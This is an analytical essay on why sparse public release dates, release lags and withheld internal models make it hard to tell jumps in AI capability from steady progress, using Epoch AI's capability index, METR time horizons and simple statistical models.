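# How Release Timing and Unreleased Models Limit the Detection of Jumps in AI Progress

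## What counts as a jump, and what the public record is made of

People outside AI companies follow AI progress mostly through test scores. After a company releases a model, testers run it on benchmarks (sets of questions and tasks), and analysts plot the scores against a date. Researchers disagree about whether the points form a smooth line or one with jumps, and part of the disagreement is about what the points represent.

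On 20 June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. No model beat that score for twelve weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September, which scores 136.6. o1-mini was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It raised the best score by more than 6 points, after a gain of less than 4 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

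Ability may have jumped that September, or it may have been rising for months inside OpenAI, in versions that no outsider could test, until the release made it visible. The points on the chart would be the same in both cases.

Whether AI progress comes in jumps affects how much warning people get. When progress is gradual, each system is a little stronger than one that companies, testers and governments have already dealt with. After a jump, they may face a much stronger system without that experience. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts links discontinuity to sudden, surprising events and to the chance that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, though it is not convinced by the arguments for expecting a large discontinuity near AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as people in general).

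### Sizing a jump in years

The definition of a jump used here comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched the history of technology for cases of sudden progress. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early it came.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years. It takes the points before the new one (there must be at least two), decides whether they follow a straight line or an exponential, and calculates their average rate. It then converts the new gain into years at that rate and subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five, so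 the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because of that last subtraction, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count a century's worth of expected progress that arrives at once after a century without any. Likewise, a company that releases nothing for a year and then releases a model better by one year of expected progress has not produced a discontinuity, even if the step looks steep.

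For September 2024, the method gives a modest discontinuity of about two years. The best score rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 (126.2, March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so o1-mini's 6.6-point gain equals roughly 2.2 years of progress, minus the twelve weeks between the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini releases. Epoch AI's rate for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, would shrink the discontinuity to a little under one year, but nobody could have used that rate at the time because it draws on models released as late as February 2025. Neither estimate is solid. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, more than twice as wide as the entire gain used to calculate the 3-point rate.

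AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *robust* only if a researcher judges that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Given the data available at the time, o1-mini would have trouble meeting that standard.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 technological trends (the project's main page counts 38) and found ten events that were robust jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858 and nuclear weapons in 1945. Another five events were robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Just under a third of the trends had at least one robust jump of more than a century, but on average only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of that size. AI Impacts offers these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it picked trends that people already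 suspected of jumping.

The AI trends in the set had only modest jumps. Chess program ratings showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and Grace found them so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that became famous for image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that covered only a couple of years. These results are a limited guide to language models, whose ECI record begins in early 2023. A ten-year threshold is not useful for so short a record, and a jump worth two years would be large. The study provides a unit for measuring jumps of that size, but no base rate for how often they occur.

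Gradual progress can look like a jump when a technology must meet some condition before it can enter the record. Until 1919 ships held every record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer had had the range, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships in 1903, too little to count as substantial. When Alcock and Brown crossed non-stop in a modified bomber, their average speed was around four times that of the fastest liner, and AI Impacts puts the jump in the speed of carrying a military payload at 351 years. Aeroplanes had gained much of that speed year by year over land, where it did not count towards the Atlantic record. Public release is a similar entry condition for AI models.

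### A higher level or a faster rate

Some jumps raise the level once, after which progress continues at the same pace or slower. The steamship *Great Eastern*, of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures no one built a bigger one for about forty years. The discovery of the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987 also changed the pace. It raised the highest known temperature of superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

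The rate of progress can change without a visible step. Suppose a model series that has been gaining 6 ECI points a year starts to gain 14. After three months it is 2 points above its old trend, which is less than the error on most scores, but after three years it is 24 points above.

Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but the first high data point is not enough to show that progress has sped up. AI Impacts generally accepts a new, faster trend only at the third data point. Later data points are available for the September 2024 step, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the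 first reasoning models.

A dispute in 2026 was about this distinction. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said that if the chart includes only public models, one can argue for a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He wrote that this explanation fails once the internal models are added, because the pace itself has increased.

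### The two measures

Epoch AI builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks, with a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the C, D and α values together from the benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives it no release dates, and this is a real strength for the present purpose, since no assumption of steady growth over time can creep into the result.

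Epoch AI defines the scale's points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The effect of a point on a model's score varies by benchmark. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on the puzzle test ARC-AGI and about 35 on another benchmark, WeirdML. For the newest models, the 90% interval is about 3 points either way, which is about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5, the best public model of June 2026, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous leader, is only 0.8 points lower, so the order of two neighbours on the chart can easily be wrong.

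A single number can also hide uneven progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities. They show Claude models doing better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model that improved sharply in one skill and not in others would show only a small rise in the index.

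METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each task takes them. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is therefore measured in hours of human work, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

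METR (2026) described the error bars on its time-horizon estimates as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR narrowed the intervals by enlarging the task set from 170 to 228 and increasing the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are still unreliable with the larger set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

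Because horizons have grown exponentially, analysts measure their growth in doublings and count a move from two hours to eight the same as one from eight to thirty-two, though the two may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the tenfold move from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a model series improved at a constant pace, its horizon would rise quickly through the range where difficulty is nearly flat and seem to jump.

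The measures still mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so linear growth in the score corresponds roughly to time horizons doubling at a steady rate.

### From training run to release

A language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a large network over weeks or months until it predicts text well. Along the way the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, that someone with access could test. The developer then trains the model further, in post-training, on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose answers a program can check. One pretrained model can go through several rounds of post-training and become several products. Ability may rise in any of these phases, so a model has no single creation date.

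Once a version of a model is good enough, the company's staff may start to work with it, which makes it an internally deployed model whether or not the public ever gets it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three such models from METR's investigation, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively, and all three were still unreleased when METR published on 5 November.

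Some models also go to outside testers before release. METR takes part in such tests, which need special access controls, and it typically takes at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in it, so readers see the results late even when the test was early. After outside testing, some models have a limited release to selected partners before general release, when anyone can sign up or pay. How long this process takes, and who decides, varies greatly between models.

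Public charts give almost no information about a model's development before release. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), plots each horizon against the model's release date, and Epoch AI's table gives one date per model, also labeled as the release date. AI Impacts dates its historical data similarly. If it knows only that progress came at some time between 2010 and 2015, it records the progress at 2015. This works well for ships and bridges, but for an AI model, the charted date is the latest one at which the ability could have appeared.

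The record is incomplete even for public models. METR asks readers not to treat its list as complete, and in May 2026 the list still lacked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Release dates are also sometimes unclear. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) with a release date of 25 January 2024, about two months or more after the date in its name. That difference is large for a series in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini were only twelve weeks apart.

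## What sparse observations can and cannot distinguish

Let C(t) be the ability, in ECI points, of the best model that exists anywhere at time t, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. Outsiders see this curve only at release dates. Suppose for the moment that scores contain no error and that developers release every model as soon as it reaches its tested ability. Two releases, at times t₁ and t₂, then tell an outsider one thing about the curve between them:

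average rate = (C(t₂) − C(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

Every path from the first score to the second has the same average rate, whether it rises steadily or stays flat for weeks and then jumps.

### A jump or a steep slope

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a model released two months after the last record should beat it by 2.5 points. If it beats the record by 6 points instead, ability may have jumped by 3.5 points overnight, on any day in those two months, and otherwise followed the trend. The two scores are also consistent with ability growing steadily at 36 points a year throughout.

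Between these two lies a range of other histories. A burst of progress that lasts τ years at a rate of r points a year fits the scores whenever

(r − 15) × τ = 3.5

so a month at 57 points a year would do, and so would a week at 197. The overnight jump is the limit as τ shrinks to zero.

AI Impacts' method gives all of these histories the same size of discontinuity. Six points equal 0.4 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the two months that have passed leaves about twelve weeks. That figure may be enough for people who first encounter the model on its release date. The histories differ a good deal for the developer's staff, because two months of steep progress would give them a series of checkpoints in which to notice it, while an overnight jump would give them none.

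Finance researchers have been able to measure how often a short burst of rapid price movement is mistaken for a jump, because exchanges record the price of every trade. *Fact or friction* (2026) compares this "tick data" with the five-minute prices that most earlier studies used. In the tick data, the share of price movement due to jumps is about a tenth of the accepted estimate. The paper attributes the difference to bursts that look like jumps when prices are sampled too rarely. Its example is the dollar–yen rate after the Japanese earthquake. Five-minute prices show two very large jumps, one in a sudden crash on 16 March and one on 18 March, when central banks intervened to weaken the yen. The tick data show almost no jumps on either day.

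Public data show AI progress only at intervals. The thirteen reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 came out 53 days apart on average. *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* (2009) develops a statistical test for telling jumps from continuous movement, a problem that, according to the paper, "only makes sense for high-frequency data". A physics paper, *Assessing the Suitability of the Langevin Equation for Analyzing Measured Data* (2023), addresses the same difficulty, that a continuous process can look discontinuous when sampled too rarely. It proposes thinning the data on purpose and watching how the statistics change as the gaps widen. A developer with weekly checkpoints could do this with its own models, but thirteen public records leave very little to thin.

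A third release, two months later, would show whether the faster pace has lasted. The next gain should be 6 points if it has, and about 2.5 if the extra 3.5 were a one-off. The third release would not show how those 3.5 points arrived. Ho and colleagues write that their framework makes it possible to detect rapid accelerations in capability, which is right for accelerations that last through several releases. An acceleration that ends before the next release leaves the same scores as a jump.

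Real data are harder to interpret than this example, even over several years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of ability, then tested how well each curve predicted later scores. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. But on any single measure, several curves that bend steadily upwards without a jump also predicted well. Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

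All of this assumes that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model a big leap or a small increment requires such a scale, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI ability provides one. Smoothly stretching the ECI scale in one place and squeezing it in another would not remove an overnight jump, but it would change how far the jump stands above the trend. Converting points into years, as AI Impacts does, removes the problem only within the range that earlier models have covered. A new record lies above that range, so its size in years depends on an extrapolation, which in turn depends on the scale.

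### Many small advances or a few large ones

In arguments about the future of AI, people usually associate "continuous" progress with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and "discontinuous" progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky leaves more room for big insights that few people see coming.

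The labels "continuous" and "discontinuous" fit badly, as some participants in the debate have pointed out. In both pictures, progress arrives in discrete pieces, such as a new training method or a better set of training problems. The pictures differ in how large the pieces are and how often they come. Continuous progress can also be hard to predict. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but nobody can extrapolate it well before it bends. A staircase with equal steps is easy to extend after the first few, even though it is discontinuous.

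A simple model makes the comparison exact. Suppose every advance adds s points, and advances arrive at random, independently of one another, often enough to add b points a year on average. There are then b/s advances a year, and an interval of d years contains bd/s of them on average. The actual number, N, follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. The gain over the interval is s × N, so

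mean gain = s × (bd/s) = bd

variance of the gain = s² × (bd/s) = bds

The size of the advances, s, cancels out of the mean, so even a trend line that fits well cannot show whether progress comes in small or large steps. Scores provide information about s only through their scatter around the line.

With b = 15 points a year and an interval of two months, which is close to the real average, the mean gain is 2.5 points. If each advance is worth half a point, an interval contains about five of them, and the gain has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the mean) of 1.1 points. If each is worth 5 points, an advance happens about every four months, and the standard deviation is 3.5 points. In the second case, 61% of two-month intervals would have no progress, 30% would have a gain of 5 points, and 9% would have a gain of 10 or more. With exact scores, an observer would soon be able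 to tell the two cases apart.

A standard error of about 1.5 points is a reasonable assumption for each score. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.41 to 161.45, and a 90% interval spans about 3.3 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.9 for o1, 2.0 for Claude Fable 5, and 2.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023).

Another Epoch AI table, published with its comparison of open and closed models, has intervals about twice as wide, with most of the extra width on the upper side. Its interval for GPT-5.5 is 155.43 to 165.84. It also gives GPT-5 an interval of about 146 to 158, while the other table fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150. The discrepancy is probably less alarming than it looks, because much of the added uncertainty seems to be common to all recent models, and a common error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. An analyst of jumps needs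 the error of the difference between two models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a new statistical method, dated November 2026, that allows direct comparisons between models.

The gain from one score to another includes the errors in both. If each score has a standard error of 1.5, the errors add 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to the variance of the gain, whatever the size of the advances.

| Standard deviation of a two-month gain, in points | Advances of 0.5 | Advances of 5 |
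|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Error of 1.5 per score | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Error of 2.8 per score | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The two worlds differ by a factor of more than three with exact scores, a factor of 1.7 with an error of 1.5, and a factor of 1.3 with the error of the GPT-4 era.

A single score usually does little to show whether progress comes in small or large advances. With normally distributed errors of 1.5 points, a measured gain of 6 points in two months is almost exactly as probable if each advance is worth half a point as if each is worth 5. Small advances can produce it through a few more advances than usual and an error in the model's favour, while large ones can produce it through a single advance and hardly any error. The six-point gain in the earlier example is therefore almost no evidence for either, though it looks like an obvious jump on a chart. A gain of 2.5 points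 favours small advances by about two to one, and a gain of 10 favours large ones by about twelve to one. Only outliers like the 10-point gain are strong evidence by themselves.

Advances surely vary in size, and the model can allow for this. Doing so replaces s in the variance with the average of s² divided by the average of s, which gives large advances extra weight. If nineteen advances in twenty add half a point and the twentieth adds 5 points, the standard deviation of the two-month gain is 2.3 points with exact scores. The rare large advances account for most of the variance, even though that world looks mostly like Christiano's.

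More frequent releases would help mainly by providing several scores on each side of a suspected jump, so that averaging reduces the error. The number of scores needed depends on the size of the jump. Comparing neighbouring models would help less, because a shorter interval shrinks the advances between them but not the error in their scores. With releases two weeks apart, neighbouring models would differ by 0.6 points on average, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.7 in the two worlds.

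Errors in estimated capability also grow as a model nears a benchmark's maximum score. The ECI formula converts an error in a model's benchmark score into an error in its capability by dividing by α × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score and α is the benchmark's slope. The value of p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0475 at p = 95%, so the same score error produces a capability error about five times as large at 95%. A model far ahead of its predecessors is the most likely to be in this position, until testers write harder questions. Charts that keep only record-setting models add further distortion, because an error in a model's favour helps it set a record.

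A period without large advances does not show that they cannot happen. *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* notes that a process that can jump may still produce a path without jumps. If advances of 5 points arrive at random, three times a year on average, a given half-year has a 22% chance of containing none.

### When the release date depends on the score

The calculations so far assume that release dates do not depend on how capable the models are. Medical statisticians have long worked with data where the equivalent assumption fails. Hospital records contain more measurements from times when patients are unwell, so a naive average makes patients look sicker than they are. Statisticians call such observation times "informative". A review cited in *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (2018) found that 86% of studies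 of irregularly collected health data did not report enough information for readers to judge whether the problem arose.

How much release timing biases an estimate depends on what is being estimated. In *Bias in mixed models when analysing longitudinal data subject to irregular observation*, Garrett, Feldman and Pullenayegum (2024) derived the bias in models of a patient's course over time that ignore why the visits happened. In their simulations, the bias was often small. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trend line through the scores, so the result offers some reassurance about estimating a rate of progress from release dates, but none about interpreting the size of single steps, as an extreme release policy shows.

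Suppose a company's best internal model improves smoothly by 15 points a year, and the company releases it whenever it is 5 points better than the one on sale. The public sees a 5-point step every four months and no change in between. The height of these steps reflects only the release policy. A company whose ability really does advance in leaps of 5 points would produce steps of the same height, so step height alone cannot distinguish smooth progress from leaps.

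The intervals between releases can still indicate the size of the advances. If each advance is half a point, the company needs ten of them before it releases, and the intervals average four months with a standard deviation of 1.3 months. If each is 5 points, it needs only one, and the intervals have the same average but a standard deviation of four months. Regular intervals would therefore point to small advances, but irregular ones would be weaker evidence of large advances, because a rival's launch or a failed safety test can also change a release date.

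Analysts can correct for informative timing if they know what drives it. The corrections assume that, given everything on record, the chance of observing a value doesn't depend on the unobserved values. *Functional principal component analysis with informative observation times* (2022) calls assumptions of this kind untestable and recommends a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumption to see how much the conclusion changes. For AI, the unrecorded factor is mostly the developer's own knowledge of the model. A more direct remedy is to add regular visits to the schedule where possible, which reduced the bias in a comparison that the 2018 paper cites. The public record contains no equivalent of regular visits for any frontier developer, because releases prompt the tests.

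### How a changing release lag alters the apparent rate

The remaining simplification is that models come out the day they are ready. Let L(t) be the release lag, the time between the date when the best public model first reached its tested ability inside the developer and the present date t, if t is a release date. The public then sees the ability of L years ago:

P(t) = C(t − L(t))

If ability grows at a steady b points a year, P(t) equals a constant plus b × (t − L(t)), and its rate of growth is

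apparent rate = b × (1 − dL/dt)

Here dL/dt is the number of years by which the lag changes per year, so it has no unit. When the lag is constant, however long, dL/dt is zero and the apparent rate equals the true rate, because the public curve is the real curve shifted to the right. When the lag shrinks, dL/dt is negative and the apparent rate is too high.

Suppose the release lag falls from seven months to two over a year, while real progress stays at 15 points a year. At the start of the year, the best public model matches what the developer had seven months earlier, and at the end it matches what the developer had two months earlier. Twelve months of releases therefore cover 17 months of progress, and the apparent rate is 15 × 17/12, or about 21 points a year, even though only the release lag has changed.

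In the opposite direction, if the release lag grows from two months to seven over a year, that year's releases show only seven months of progress. Real progress of 26 points a year would look like 15. A developer could speed up by 70% while its public results stayed on the old trend.

A shrinking release lag can make progress look faster than it is only for a limited time, because the lag cannot fall below zero. If the lag starts at seven months, its shrinking can add at most seven months of progress, or about 9 points, to the apparent gain. After that, the apparent rate drops back to the true one. A growing lag has no such limit, so it can keep making progress look slower than it is.

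A shrinking lag can account for at most part of the rise from 6 to 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds with reasoning models. Explaining the whole rise would require 14 = 6 × (1 − dL/dt), which means the lag shrank by 1.33 years per year. The reasoning models' records span 21 months, over which the lag would have fallen by 28 months. Because the lag cannot be negative, it must have been at least 28 months at the start. A developer would then have had a model as capable as o1-mini by May 2022, ten months before GPT-4 came out, which is not credible.

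The alternative is much harder to dismiss over shorter periods. Within a single year, a lag that shrinks by five months raises the apparent rate by a factor of 1.4, and a lag that shrinks by eleven months raises it by a factor of 1.9. Determining how long real lags have been, and whether they have shrunk, requires looking at the histories of particular models.

Because the public sees C(t − L), a true speed-up inside a developer also appears in its releases one lag later, and an analyst who stops at the latest public model misses the most recent progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 gave a slope ratio (the rate of improvement after a chosen date divided by the rate before it) of 1.7, and that METR, which added newer unreleased models, estimated 1.9. The difference is in the expected direction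 but well within the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

Lags that vary from model to model, with no trend, add noise to the scores. If they scatter by a month around their average, then at 15 points a year they add 1.25 points of scatter to each score, nearly as much as the measurement error. With both sources of noise included, the standard deviation of a two-month gain becomes 3.0 points for advances of half a point and 4.5 for advances of 5 points, which makes the two worlds even harder to distinguish.

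A related effect occurs even without a lag. Some charts carry the best score forward each day until a better model arrives, so the best public model is on average half as old as the interval between records. If that interval shortens from six months to two over a year, the average age falls from three months to one, and underlying progress of 15 points a year looks like 17.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* guarded against this by also drawing straight lines between successive records, and its main conclusions held either way.

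### Which way each bias runs

Each distortion can fake some verdicts and hide others.

| What happens | What it can fake | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Long intervals between releases | A jump, when a short burst falls inside one interval; smooth progress, when a jump averages out | The date and suddenness of a jump; a faster rate, until the next release |
| Shrinking release lag | A faster rate | A slowdown |
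| Growing release lag | Smooth progress or a slowdown | A faster rate |
| Strongest model held back, then released | A slowdown, followed by a jump | Smooth progress |
| One large advance released in instalments | A faster rate | A jump |

The time between releases matters most for detecting real jumps of modest size. Suppose a company's scores rise 15 points a year, plus a single overnight jump of 5 points. If the releases before and after the jump are two months apart, the gain between them is 7.5 points, three times what the trend predicts. If they are a year apart, the gain is 20 points against an expected 15. Small advances and score errors together produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points in one-year gains, so an analyst would have no good reason to suspect a jump.

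Holding a model back produces the most convincing false jump. Suppose a developer's ability grows smoothly at 15 points a year, but for six months the company withholds its strongest models and sells weaker versions that improve at 5 points a year. The best public score rises by 2.5 points while the best internal score rises by 7.5. Two months later the company releases its best model, now 10 points above the starting level. The best public score rises by 7.5 points in those two months, a rate of 45 points a year, and AI Impacts' method gives a discontinuity of four months.

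This apparent jump disappears over a longer baseline. Over the full eight months, the record gained 10 points, a rate of 15 a year, so the release only returned it to the old trend line. A real jump would have carried the record above that line and kept it there. This check fails if the developer also shortens its usual release lag. If a developer that normally releases its models after a four-month lag releases this one immediately, the record will land 5 points above the old line without any jump in ability.

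Releasing an advance in instalments can instead hide a real jump. Suppose a developer makes a 5-point advance overnight and spreads it over its next four releases, two months apart, so that each model gains 1.25 points more than the trend. The public record rises at 22.5 points a year for eight months, then returns to the trend of 15. Even an analyst with error-free scores and every release date would report eight months of faster progress and no jump.

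## What the public release record shows

How much these distortions matter depends on how often outsiders get a new score. Epoch AI calculated how long each record-holder stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1, and the median lead through June 2026 was about seven weeks.

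### How dense the record is

Epoch AI counts 17 models that have taken the lead on its index since GPT-4. The table it published with that count shows only 16, with GPT-5.5 Pro on top. In a later table, Claude Fable 5 leads and brings the total to 17. The count varies by one between editions of the index because Epoch AI refits every score when it adds benchmarks or models.

*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports 17 changes of lead, but in eight of them OpenAI overtook itself. A newer tally by the website Globaia, which draws on Epoch AI's data, shows the record passing between companies 12 times, with a current top score of 174. The Decoder also observes that the steps between leaders have become faster but smaller. Sampling a steadily rising curve more often would produce the same pattern.

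Most model releases do not set a record. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about four a month. Epoch AI's index had scores for 168 models released since January 2023, and about one in ten of them set a record.

Individual developers used to release flagship models much further apart. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Anthropic took nearly 15 months to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI then released five numbered successors to GPT-5 in eleven months, an average of 67 days apart, and Anthropic released six successors to Opus 4 an average of 71 days apart.

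Charts usually show a model's US release date. GovAI found that users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers could use the model immediately through Anthropic's API. By the time the web version arrived in the EU, OpenAI had already retaken the record with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, is the most careful attempt to get a verdict out of this record. It uses four measures:

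- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes it back to March 2022
- METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm, so that steady doubling makes a straight line
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from question-by-question results on several sets of hard problems
- an index built from WeirdML, a programming test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

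An analyst then has to decide which releases to plot, and Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways. The first keeps only models that beat every earlier model at release. The second keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two have a value for every day. The "daily max" carries the best score forward until a better model arrives, and the "daily interpolated" version draws a straight line from each record to the next.

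Carrying the best score forward shows a false acceleration when records become more frequent, as described earlier. The interpolated version removes it by rising steadily between records, so it does not fall behind in the gaps.

Interpolation, however, makes the value on any day inside a gap depend on a model that came out later, and it spreads any gain evenly across the gap. This has little effect on an estimate of the rate of progress, but it hides jumps. For example, a sudden gain of six points between two records six months apart becomes a slope of one point a month.

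Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each version, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, several kinds of upward curve, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested the curves as forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, measured its errors on later scores, added one more observation, and repeated the process. It had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped single observations or a tenth of the days at a time. Epoch AI calls this last check approximate and does not present it as a formal statistical test.

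A pair of lines fitted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as steeply. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent training at work under such tight limits. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change in slope.

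Two things weaken the result slightly. The winning curve depends on labeling which models are reasoning models, and nobody could have used that label at the start of the ECI test in June 2024, because the first such models came out in September. The measures also overlap. The mathematics index and the ECI both draw on Epoch AI's benchmark results, and all three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Still, a doubling that appears in both METR's tasks and the ECI is hard to attribute to one unusual benchmark.

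### What agreement across the four versions proves

The conclusions held in all four versions. The acceleration also appears among the named releases, so looking only at record-setters does not explain it. It remains after interpolation, so the growing number of releases does not explain it either.

But every version uses public dates. If the release lag shrank over the period, all four versions would show the same false speed-up, so their agreement is not evidence against a shrinking lag.

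The rise in level is even more sensitive to release timing than the rate. Straight lines fitted to the non-reasoning and reasoning records in Epoch AI's table have slopes of 6.4 and 14.2 points a year, consistent with its published figures of 6 and 14. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini was released, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Suppose non-reasoning models had typically waited four months longer for release than reasoning models. Dating every model by when it reached its ability would then move the non-reasoning line back four months further than the reasoning line. At 6.4 points a year, four months is 2.1 points, so the step would shrink from 4.7 points to 2.6. A difference of about nine months would remove the step and leave only a change in slope.

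If the delay before release had instead been four months longer for reasoning models, the true step would be 6.8 points. A four-month difference in either direction is plausible, since o1 existed for months before its release. A different interpolation method would not show the direction of the difference.

Public dates can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI's table lists both the release date of the tested version and the date the model was first published. For o3, these are 16 April 2025 and 20 December 2024. o3's score comes 15 days after o1's by publication date and four months after by release date. The 4.4-point gain looks like a leap over 15 days but like ordinary progress over four months. The score is for the April version, so dating it to December may overstate what the model could do then.

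### Thinning the record

The release record itself illustrates the effect of missing data. Epoch AI's later table lists the following record-setters from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
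| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
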